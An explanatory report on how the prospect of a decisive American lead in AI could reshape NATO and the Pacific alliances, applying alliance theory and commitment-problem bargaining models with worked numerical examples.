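# How an Expected Decisive Lead in AI Affects Alliances Between Democracies

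## What a decisive AI lead is and why allies care about it now

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence so large that the state with it could get its way against every other state and keep that position. No state has such a lead, but some AI company leaders and security analysts think the United States could gain one within years. Most countries that depend on the United States for their defence are democracies that build few leading AI models themselves. Their governments have to consider what their alliances are worth if the United States may soon need them far less, or be able to protect them far better.

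The alliances in question are NATO, which joins the United States and Canada to thirty states in and around Europe, and the American defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and Australia. None of them obliges the United States to go to war automatically. Article 5 of the NATO treaty counts an attack on one member as an attack on all, but requires each member to take only the action it "deems necessary". Under the Pacific treaties, each side promises only to act to meet a common danger in line with its own constitution. The United States also promises to defend all these allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy known as extended deterrence. The alliances therefore depend heavily on what allies believe the United States will want to do later, and a large AI lead could change that.

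### The terms

Transformative AI means AI able to change economic and military power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Superintelligence, a stronger notion, means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Several states could have either one at the same time, leaving none of them ahead, so a separate term, decisive strategic advantage, refers to the lead itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. He asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence, whether run by a company or a state, would be far enough ahead of the next one to dominate it. From 2024 the idea moved into writing on national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series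 *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. Also in 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hoped that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of AI lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue opponents by non-nuclear means, though their nuclear weapons would still deter it. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. If the United States had only subnuclear dominance, Russia and China could still threaten nuclear war, so allies would still need American nuclear protection, and providing it would still be risky. With a strategic monopoly, the United States could protect, abandon or coerce an ally at almost no risk to itself.

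### Why a small lead might grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by people who expect such an outcome. In their account, the process starts when AI systems do most AI research. The pace of progress then depends on the quality of the best available system rather than on human experts. The state with the best system improves it fastest, so its rivals fall further behind. AI also helps to design better chips, which limits how much shortages of chips or energy slow the process. The leading state then uses its AI for cyberattacks that disable an enemy's power to retaliate, missile defences, coordinated drone swarms and automated factories. Eventually it can stop every other AI programme by force or threat, which makes its lead permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues add an economic route. If AI agents can do skilled work, a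 state's output depends on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it on.

The argument depends mostly on the step from faster research to a wider gap between states. A simple model shows what this step requires. Let *A* be a state's AI capability, and suppose it grows at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *g*·*A*^(1+*b*), where *g* is a constant and *b* measures how strongly current AI speeds up later research. A second state follows the same path some months behind.

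- If *b* is zero, growth is exponential and the leader's capability stays a fixed multiple of the follower's. The multiple can still be large: with a doubling every month, a follower seven months behind has 1/128 of the leader's capability.
- If *b* is above zero, the multiple rises without limit, and a lag of a few months becomes enormous.
- If *b* is below zero, because each discovery makes the next one harder, the multiple shrinks towards one and the lead fades.

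Nobody knows the value of *b*. The arithmetic also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

### Reasons for doubt

In practice, followers learn a good deal. Many developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough chips can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips, finds that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills and found that two recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

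Chinese models, many of them open-weight, show a similar pattern. By Epoch AI's index, they trailed American models by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind. These lags should be getting longer if the lead has begun to compound, but so far they show no clear trend. This is only weak evidence against a compounding lead, because the comparisons cover only models that the public can use and would miss a lead inside the laboratories. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also suggests that the gap may be widening because American firms now use AI to build their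 next models. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

How large the American lead looks depends on the test. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the lead, citing a ranking in front-end coding. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, relays a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from about 9 percent in May to 3 percent after a September release. The gap looks larger on harder tasks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on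 average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. This hacking test is surely a better guide to military power than the coding ranking. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days.

Hardware sets another limit. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) faster than the world's total has grown, by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips allows. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and speeding up the build-out further would require dramatic economic changes. Even if AI designs better chips, companies will still need to build factories to make them.

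Nuclear weapons are the last and perhaps hardest obstacle to a strategic monopoly. A state would have to find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile shield that stops a retaliatory strike. Hendrycks and colleagues list both as possibilities, but no state can do either today. They also expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close, by cyberattack or strikes on data centres.

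A broader sceptical view, which Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", holds that AI will take over much human work without giving any state a weapon that beats all others. On this view what matters is diffusion, meaning how widely an economy uses AI, and a country can do that well without inventing the models. Even if this view is right, allies would have reason to worry, because a lead well short of domination could still leave their hospitals, banks and armed forces running on systems that another state can switch off.

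### Who leads, and whom the leader needs

The United States leads in both compute and models. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records; Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts models that Epoch AI considers notable; and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which simply assumes that China's share will grow to 15 percent.

| Measure | United States | China | Others |
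|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Notable models released in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada and France 1 each |
| Projected share of compute in 2031 (Europe 2031) | about 69% | about 15% | Europe about 5%; all others about 11% |

An ally may host a large data centre without controlling it, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. China is far behind in hardware. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) describes the frontier in models as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of capable Chinese developers behind them. The allies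 are hardly in this contest. They are middle powers, wealthy or influential states that cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. The table shows one democracy leading in AI and the rest depending on it, though American writers often say that "democracies" should lead.

The lead is also in private hands. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, another analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares about $3.3 billion of federal non-defence AI research in 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. It warns that firms could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute. An American promise of access would be worth little to an ally unless it also bound the companies.

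In hardware, the United States depends on its partners. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and supplies two of the three critical components that Epoch AI tracks, advanced wafers and packaging. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the third, high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese firms dominate the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmaking needs. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have defence treaties with the United States, but Taiwan does not. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues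 that the United States cannot match China's scale alone and "only a coalition can".

### What allies might do, and why they need not wait

An ally that expects the United States to pull far ahead could respond in several ways, and alliance theories disagree about which it will choose.

- It can honour its commitments as before, and go on spending, hosting bases and planning with the United States.
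- It can bandwagon, that is, side with the stronger state in the hope of protection or reward, for example by adopting American models throughout its government and copying Washington's export rules.
- It can hedge, keeping the alliance while preparing for its failure. Sovereign AI, meaning models or compute that a state can keep running without another state's consent, is the obvious example.
- It can balance against the stronger state, by building up its own strength or by joining others, China included.
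- It can pool money, chips and researchers with other allies to build what none could afford alone.
- It can bargain for access, trading what the United States needs, such as machines, memory or sites for data centres, for a guarantee that it will keep the use of the best models and chips.

Dependence and hedging are hard to tell apart from outside. A European data centre full of Nvidia chips deepens dependence if it runs an American company's model under that company's control, but it is a hedge if it runs an open-weight model that the government can operate by itself. A government may want both and describe either as loyalty to the alliance.

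Allies have reason to act before a decisive lead exists. Data centres, chip factories and weapons programmes take years, so a state that begins only once the gap is plain has probably begun too late. Segal notes that if AI systems learn to improve themselves rapidly, middle powers "will never be able to catch up". Allies may also lose bargaining power. The Netherlands and South Korea have the most leverage while the United States cannot do without Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips, and an AI that could redesign the supply chain would reduce it. Rivals who expect to fall behind can act far more drastically. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Allies have milder options, but they also have limited time to act.

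Allied governments already hold some version of this expectation. In April 2026, as Axios reported, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The alliance did not predict, however, that one member would dominate the rest.

No known study directly measures how expecting a decisive American lead in AI changes what allies do. Such a study would have to compare allies that expect the lead with similar allies that do not, which is difficult because governments rarely publish their forecasts. American allies also had other reasons to reconsider their position in 2025 and 2026, including tariffs and the war in Ukraine, so a new European data centre is weak evidence by itself that they are responding to an expected AI lead. The available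 evidence is indirect and comes from theories of alliance, models of bargaining, scenario exercises, the early history of nuclear weapons, allied reactions to American controls on chips and models, and opinion surveys.

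## What alliance theory predicts when one ally pulls far ahead

Most theories of alliances between unequal states date from between 1966 and 2008 and deal with armies, bases and nuclear weapons, so we can only infer what they imply about AI. Many of their examples come from the American alliances formed after 1945. An alliance tightens when its members rely on one another more and make firmer promises, and loosens when they rely on one another less or start to doubt the promises. A weak state may cling to a strong one out of fear, so a tight alliance can still be an unhappy one.

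### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, explained much of what allies do by their fear of abandonment, in which an ally fails to honour its commitment, and of entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a conflict they do not want. Firm support makes an ally less likely to leave but may make it more reckless, while holding back can restrain it but risks driving it away. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw that closer ties with France and Russia alarmed Germany, but he kept them because he feared losing both partners.

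A state's fear of abandonment depends on how much it needs its ally, and Snyder distinguished two kinds of need. Direct dependence is the need for an ally's help against an attack, while indirect dependence is an interest in keeping the ally out of a rival's control. The stronger partner usually has little direct dependence but considerable indirect dependence. Germany could defend itself against Russia before 1914, provided that Russia had not conquered Austria first. In the Cold War the United States could survive without European help, but it could not easily abandon Europe because it wanted to contain Soviet power. Snyder thought this was a major reason NATO's members could quarrel so freely in the early 1980s.

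A decisive AI lead would reduce the United States' indirect dependence on its allies. While the race with China is close, the United States has a strong reason to keep Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory factories out of Chinese control. Most of that reason would disappear once China could no longer threaten the United States even with those assets. Snyder's theory therefore implies a tight alliance during the race and a well-founded fear of abandonment after it. Because allies can foresee this, a commitment problem arises, in which a deal both sides want may fail because one side will later be able and tempted to break it.

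The leader also gains bargaining power. Snyder observed that a state has more power over its ally when its commitment is weak and ambiguous than when it is firm. Before 1914, France was in a stronger bargaining position than Britain and got a firmer promise from it, but had to offer Russia a firmer promise of its own. A United States that needed its allies less could keep its promises vague and ask for more in return.

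Allies would also have more reason to fear entrapment. If rivals sabotage an AI project that comes close to dominance, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, an ally that hosts American data centres could become a target in a conflict it did not start. Rubin (2026) uses Snyder's dilemma to argue that a state may justifiably breach a defence pledge if it reasonably believes imminent entrapment is highly likely and cannot reduce the danger by raising its concerns. A government that expected an American strike on a Chinese AI laboratory might use this argument. But for a state with a hostile neighbour and no other protector, abandonment is probably the larger worry.

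### Siding with the leader or against it

In *The origins of alliances*, Walt concluded from a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 that states balance against threats, not simply against the strongest state. A simple balance-of-power theory, by contrast, predicts that the allies will turn against the United States as it pulls ahead. Walt treats power as only one part of a threat, along with nearness, offensive capability and apparent intentions. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, against a Soviet Union that was closer and looked more hostile.

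An AI lead would worsen most of these factors. It would raise American power and offensive capability and make distance matter less, since the United States could cut off access to a model or launch a cyberattack as easily in Denmark as in Canada. Allied reactions would depend heavily on how they read American intentions. *Legacy or Liability?* (Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of American alliances for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that some recent policies, such as the Trump administration's broad tariffs, appear to have eroded trust.

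Allies that fear a much stronger partner may still be unable to do much about it. In *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2008), Walt later considered the years after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. He expected a lone superpower to depend less on allies and to prefer bilateral deals or ad hoc coalitions that it could dominate. Lesser powers would worry about its strength but find it hard to act together, so he thought they were unlikely to balance against it militarily unless it began a major effort to expand. They would instead use diplomacy and institutions to limit its influence, a strategy called "soft balancing". Medium powers might ally with one another to reduce their dependence on it, while weaker states would seek its help against local enemies.

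The record of those years mostly fits. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, a study of how victorious states build international order, noted that the United States led its nearest rival by a larger margin than any leading state in three centuries, and that very few states were trying to balance against it. Selden found that many states even strengthened their security cooperation with the United States between 2001 and 2009, when its foreign policy was unpopular abroad, and that they did so largely because Russia and China were growing stronger near them. An ally's choice may depend more on its neighbours than on the size of the American lead.

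Snyder pointed out that a state often does best by joining the weaker coalition and making it the stronger one, because it can then demand a large share of the gains. Suppose the United States has a strength of 5, China 4 and an undecided middle power 2. Either side wins with the middle power's help, so both will compete for its support. If AI raises American strength to 10, the middle power can no longer change the result, and neither side needs to offer it anything.

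This gives allies a reason to bandwagon early, while their support still earns a reward. Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that states often join the stronger side for gain and not only out of fear. Walt, by contrast, expected bandwagoning to remain rare even with a single superpower. His evidence may not apply to a strategic monopoly, because Russia and China kept their nuclear deterrents throughout the period he studied.

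### Who pays for the shared defence

Allies share the benefits of an alliance but often not the costs. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, attributed this to the fact that deterring an enemy makes every member safer, whether or not it paid. Each state compares the full cost of another unit of defence with only its own share of the benefit, so the alliance as a whole buys too little.

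A simplified version of Olson and Zeckhauser's model shows why the largest member pays most. Suppose member *i* values a total amount of defence *Q* at *a*ᵢ·ln(*Q*), where *a*ᵢ measures how much it cares about defence, and each unit costs *c*. It buys defence until the total reaches *a*ᵢ/*c*. Let the large ally have *a* = 8, the small one *a* = 2, and let *c* = 1. Alone, the large ally would buy 8 units and the small one 2. Together, the large ally still buys 8, and the small one buys none because the total already exceeds the 2 units it would buy alone. The total that is best for the two allies combined is 10. Olson and Zeckhauser found the outcome less extreme, though still lopsided, once they accounted for a state spending more freely on defence when it is richer.

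Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on 14 NATO members. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 percent, and across the alliance larger economies tended to spend a larger share (a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match). The sample is small, and Portugal, then fighting an independence movement in Angola, came second at 7.7 percent. The stronger evidence comes from NATO's shared depots and pipelines, where each member paid a fixed percentage of every addition. There the larger economies paid a smaller share of their income. On Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63 percent of the members' combined income and paid about 74 percent of their military spending, but only 37 percent of the cost of shared infrastructure. Host countries also gained construction income and facilities, which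 explains part of the difference.

A large AI lead would at first make free riding worse. If AI halved the leader's cost of defence in the example above, the leader would buy 16 units and the small ally would still buy none. Allies would argue more over burden sharing, though NATO has survived such arguments for most of its history.

A decisive lead in AI could weaken smaller allies' position in two ways. First, access to an AI model is easier to withhold from a single ally than deterrence is, because the supplier can switch off that country's accounts. An ally that wants American AI to defend its power grid must therefore offer money or policy concessions instead of free riding. Second, the leader's threats to abandon an ally would become credible. Olson and Zeckhauser thought small allies usually had the bargaining advantage, because a large state that let one fall would strengthen the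 common enemy and harm itself. A state with a decisive lead would lose little if an ally fell, so small allies would no longer have that advantage.

Distrust need not reduce an alliance's total strength. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed that suspicious allies keep larger forces, since they arm partly for private reasons. If a European government built its own AI because it distrusted Washington, it would still add to the allies' combined capability. If the allies wanted to build AI jointly, the pipeline example suggests that each should pay a fixed percentage of the cost of every new data centre.

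### Security in exchange for autonomy

James Morrow's *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) treats an alliance between unequal states as a trade. The weaker state gets security, meaning the ability to preserve arrangements it likes. The stronger state gets autonomy, meaning the freedom to pursue changes it wants, for example through bases on the ally's soil or a say in its policies. Morrow tested the model on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He expected unequal alliances to last longer than those between equals, because a change in the weaker state's strength hardly affects what it has to offer.

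Morrow also predicted that an ally with growing military capabilities will demand more autonomy from its partner, according to Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*. Applied to AI, this means Washington would ask more of its allies as its lead grew. It might want them to copy its export controls, host data centres and remove Chinese equipment from their networks. Allies would probably agree to much of this, because American protection would be worth more to them, and the alliance would become tighter and less equal.

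A state with a decisive strategic advantage already gets its way against all others, so it would have very little use for the extra autonomy it gains when a weaker ally offers bases or obedience in exchange for protection. The ally would still want protection, but the leader would have less reason to provide it.

Japan's history suggests that such bargains adjust slowly. Miyaoka shows that Japanese military spending rose over six decades, apart from the 2000s, and that Japan expanded its defence cooperation with the United States. Yet the area of American bases in Japan changed little between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan kept paying towards their costs, although a stronger Japan might have been expected to reclaim some autonomy, as some scholars argue for South Korea. Miyaoka suggests that the bases also protect Japan, because an attack on them would draw the United States into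 a war, and that Washington fears it could not get a base back once it gave it up. Japan is only one case, and the weaker partner was the one growing. Still, both reasons would make the United States slow to leave even if AI reduced the military value of its bases.

### Whether the leader would bind itself

Some strong states have accepted limits on their own power. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry compares the settlements after the great wars and argues that a state with a sudden windfall of power can dominate the others, abandon them, or build a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to calm their fears of domination and abandonment, which it can do by joining institutions that restrain it. The weaker states then accept its leadership because the institutions "limit the returns to power".

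The United States bound itself to weaker states through institutions between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of NATO, the United Nations and the Bretton Woods economic institutions. Ikenberry expects such binding to be easier when the gap in power is large, because the leader has more room to give up short-term gains and the weaker states have more reason to want guarantees. He also expects it to work better among democracies, whose institutions are harder to abandon. Both conditions seem to favour binding if the United States holds an AI lead. It could bind itself by giving allies a treaty right of access to the best models, or by giving their officials a vote on how it uses them.

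Ikenberry later gave reasons for doubt in *Power and liberal order* (2005). He argues that a lone superpower loses less than others when talks fail, which tempts it to renegotiate old bargains and deal with each ally separately. American policy after 1945 already differed by region. In Europe the United States wanted much, including a united continent and a bulwark against communism, so it accepted the constraints of NATO. In East Asia it wanted less and was more dominant, so it made bilateral pacts that left it freer.

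His account also gives a leader that expects its advantage to fade a reason to bind itself while it is strong, because rules can preserve some of the benefits. This reason is strongest when the lead is large and the leader expects to lose it. A decisive strategic advantage, by definition, does not fade, so American officials who believed that their lead in AI would be permanent would have little need to build goodwill for later.

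The theory rests on few historical cases, mainly the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The Soviet threat also explains part of the 1945 settlement, and Ikenberry himself doubts that a formal alliance would have formed in the same way without the Cold War.

### Whether democracies keep their promises better

If democracies keep their word more often than other states, allies can worry less about an American lead. In a history of NATO, Thies argues that members of older alliances often feared their partners as future rivals, whereas democracies disagree without fearing each other. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, reports that alliances formed among other states between 1815 and 1944 lasted less than 10 years on average, while American alliances since the Second World War have averaged more than 40. These figures fit the arguments of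 Thies, Ikenberry and Morrow equally well.

Statistical studies disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies. Kurt Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies last longer than other alliances. But many alliances never face a war, so how long they last does not show whether their members would honour them. States fail to honour defensive alliances about 25 percent of the time, according to research cited in *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization*. In 2003 Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies broke their alliance promises less often than other states in wars between 1816 and 1944. A year later Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found the opposite, that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid in war. They argued that elections bring in new leaders and majorities who feel less bound by old promises.

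Leeds's other results are more worrying for American allies. Major powers broke their promises more often than minor ones, and so did states whose power had changed substantially since they signed. The United States is a democracy, which is reassuring, but with a new AI lead it would also be a major power whose power had changed substantially. Her data stop in 1944, before any of the present American alliances existed.

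Domestic politics may have weakened American promises since then. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* reports experiments with 1,896 American voters in 2021–22 and 625 in 2023. Support for defending South Korea held up fairly well across scenarios, but Republicans were less supportive than Democrats. Messages from party leaders and hostile language could shift opinion, while appeals to duty had little effect. A president who wanted to break a promise might therefore be able to limit the political damage. Leppo surveyed South Koreans and found that an unreliable partner reduces trust in the agreement and support for military integration.

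### What a leader would still need from its allies

Most of these predictions depend on how much the United States would still want from its allies if it were far ahead. Chivvis and colleagues give the most detailed account of what allies provide today, rating seven of them in eight areas of competition with China: keeping advanced technology from China, controlling investment there, making chips, supplying critical minerals, military support in the Indo-Pacific, joint weapons production, influence in international institutions, and influence in developing countries.

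Japan rated "very important" in seven of the eight, at a low risk of drawing the United States into a war. Australia contributes less, also at low risk. South Korea makes chips, but it needs a large American military commitment and could draw the United States into a war with North Korea. Britain, France and Germany can offer only modest military help in Asia but more in technology and diplomacy. The Philippines matters mainly for its location. Chivvis and colleagues admit that the ratings are subjective, and they measure an ally's value only in competition with China. If an AI lead ended that competition, much of that value would disappear.

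A lead would affect the eight areas unequally. AI might replace some of what allies provide in intelligence and strike power, and reduce the need for bases close to China. It would not by itself produce minerals or votes at the United Nations, or quickly replace Dutch and Korean chip suppliers. Chivvis and colleagues also note that any one ally becomes less important as the network of allies becomes more resilient.

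The United States would also need foreign markets. *Trade and asymmetric alliances* presents evidence that strong states ally with much weaker ones partly to protect their trade from outside interference and internal conflict. American AI companies need foreign customers to help pay for their data centres, and rich allies are the obvious ones. Washington therefore has a reason to protect these allies, but less reason to give them a say in its decisions.

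Legitimacy is harder to measure. Ikenberry (2005) points out that other states accepted American power more easily in the Cold War, when it served a common defence, than when the United States was the only superpower. This had practical consequences in the occupation of Iraq. The United States could not bring in its main NATO partners, so it lacked a ready pool of trained reinforcements and had to persuade governments one by one to send troops. An army that relied far more on machines would need allied troops less.

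Fighting together may also become harder. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erik Lin-Greenberg argued that AI could strain interoperability, the ability of allied forces to share data, communications and equipment well enough to operate as one. Some allies will adopt the technology faster than others, and governments may refuse to share the sensitive data that joint systems need. AI also leaves less time for decisions, and allies need time to consult each other.

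A large American lead would make each of these problems worse. If American systems picked and struck targets within minutes, an allied staff that needed hours to agree would either slow the operation or drop out of it. The United States could give allies the same systems, which would tie them closely to American technology and rules for its use. It could also give them separate tasks, such as guarding ports, or fight alone. Leaving allies out is easier for a state that does not need the extra forces, but it would make joint planning and exercises less useful to both sides.

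### The predictions compared

| Theory | Prediction for an expected AI lead | Condition that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment and entrapment (Snyder) | Tighter during the race, looser after it | Whether the leader still needs to keep allies out of a rival's hands |
| Balance of threat (Walt) | Tighter for allies with a dangerous neighbour; otherwise hedging | Whether allies see the leader's intentions as friendly |
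| Burden sharing (Olson and Zeckhauser) | More free riding and more quarrels, but little change in the alliance itself | Whether the leader can withhold its AI from allies that do not pay |
| Security for autonomy (Morrow) | Tighter and less equal, then looser if the lead is decisive | Whether allies still have something the leader wants |
| Self-binding (Ikenberry) | Tighter if the lead is large but temporary; looser if it is permanent | Whether the leader expects its advantage to fade |
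| Democratic reliability (Gaubatz, Leeds) | Tighter than among other states, though the evidence conflicts | Whether democratic institutions outweigh a sudden change in power |
| Interoperability (Lin-Greenberg) | Looser in joint operations | Whether the leader shares its systems and waits for allied decisions |

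## Why a future lead can undermine promises made today

Suppose the United States asks its allies for chipmaking machines and memory chips now, and promises them a share of what its AI produces once it is far ahead. The allies have to deliver first, and their deliveries help make the United States strong enough to do without them by the time it has to share. An ally that foresees this may refuse the deal, even though both sides could gain a lot from it. Political scientists worked out the logic of this commitment problem to explain wars, long before anyone applied it to AI.

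### Why states can miss a deal that suits both

War destroys things, so two states in a dispute should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two reasons they sometimes fail to. The first is that governments bluff about their strength and resolve, and so misjudge each other. The second is the commitment problem, in which one side will later "have an incentive to renege on the terms" and no higher authority can hold it to its word.

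In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. One of them is growing stronger, and its chance of winning a war will soon rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂. After that it will demand a share to match its new strength, and the other state will have to accept. The rising state can offer compensation beforehand, but the most it can give up today is the whole of today's benefit. The weakening state does better to attack at once if

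δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is its cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. Patient governments have a δ close to 1, so the right-hand side almost vanishes and even a modest shift in power can lead to war. This is partly because Fearon treats war as a one-off cost, which counts for little against an endless stream of benefits. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets war destroy a fraction *d* of all later benefits instead. For patient states the deal then fails once the rise in the chance of winning, Δ, is large enough that Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war would destroy 20 percent of the benefits, the chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

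Neither state in Fearon's model has to be greedy or mistaken about the other. The weakening state fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects an attack. Before 1914, Russian leaders might have liked to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans, but Austria would have given way to a stronger Russia, which would then have pushed further, whatever its original aims. Allies can likewise trust the present American government completely and still doubt that a long-term deal will be kept. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) add that a country's aims can change, because new leaders take office and because dominance may tempt existing leaders once it comes within reach.

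Powell found a general rule behind such cases. The most a rising state can credibly promise is everything there is to divide, minus what it will be able to secure for itself later. If the other side can get more than that by acting now, no deal holds. Bargaining therefore fails when power shifts within one period by more than the surplus a deal would create. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because a state that rises slowly can compensate the other side along the way.

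Chips and lithography machines complicate bargaining because they are themselves sources of power, so each shipment strengthens the leader for the next round. Fearon gives the similar example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell shows that a bargain can survive if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a sudden jump can wreck it. If the AI lead grows steadily, allies could demand more for each successive shipment. If AI research speeds up abruptly at some threshold, they cannot know which shipment will be the last they can demand anything for.

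Allies will not go to war with the United States over chip sales. Their nearest equivalent is withholding supplies, which, like war, harms both sides and leaves them with less to share. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the original argument to rivals and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

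### A worked example

In this invented example, if an ally supplies the United States, the two countries together gain 100 now and 1,000 later, after the American lead. The ally gets 40 now, but it can enforce a claim to only 5 percent of the later gains, or 50, because the United States no longer needs it. Its total is 90. If the ally withholds its supplies and this prevents the lead, the joint gains fall to 80 now and 800 later. But the ally is still useful, so it keeps 30 percent of each, for a total of 24 + 240 = 264.

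| What happens | Ally now | Ally later | Ally total | US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally supplies and trusts the promise | 40 | 50 | 90 | 1,010 |
| Ally supplies and gets all of today's gain | 100 | 50 | 150 | 950 |
| Ally withholds and prevents the lead | 24 | 240 | 264 | 616 |
| Both keep a deal worth 300 to the ally | 40 | 260 | 300 | 800 |
| Ally withholds but the lead comes anyway | 24 | 50 | 74 | 1,006 |

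Even if the United States handed over all of today's 100, the ally would end up with 150, far less than the 264 it would get by withholding cooperation. So it withholds, and the two share 880 instead of 1,100. Both would prefer the deal worth 300 to the ally, or any other that gave it between 264 and 484, but they cannot have one because the United States would later gain by breaking it. The result also follows from Powell's rule, because the amount the United States can secure for itself rises by 334, from 616 to 950, while cooperation adds only 220 to the total.

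The example assumes the United States cannot borrow against its later gains. If it could raise 114 from American investors, who can enforce their claims in American courts, it could pay the ally 214 today and the deal would go through. But Congress would have to agree to pay allies far in advance for goods they now sell at market prices, which seems unlikely.

A larger later share also solves the problem if the United States cannot take it back. With 40 now, the ally breaks even when it can enforce a claim to 22.4 percent of the later 1,000. Above that, it gains by cooperating even without a guarantee, so it does not need an equal share.

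The ally's decision also depends on how likely it thinks a decisive lead is. Suppose it expects its supplies to give the United States such a lead with probability *r*, and expects to keep 30 percent of the 1,000 otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 40 + 50*r* + 300(1 − *r*), which is more than 264 as long as *r* is below about 30 percent. Between 30 and 54 percent, the United States can keep the ally in the deal by paying more today. Above 54 percent, no payment out of today's gains is enough. The prospect of a decisive lead can therefore break a deal years before anyone has that lead, and American officials who predict dominance make their own promises harder to believe.

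### When the lead comes anyway

Withholding cooperation makes sense for an ally only if it stops the United States from getting its lead. Otherwise, the ally receives 24 + 50 = 74 by withholding and 40 + 50 = 90 by cooperating. A lone ally therefore cooperates and bets on the leader's goodwill, which some scenario writers call the "Vassal's Wager". It also has little leverage, because its refusal lowers the United States' payoff by only 4 out of 1,010.

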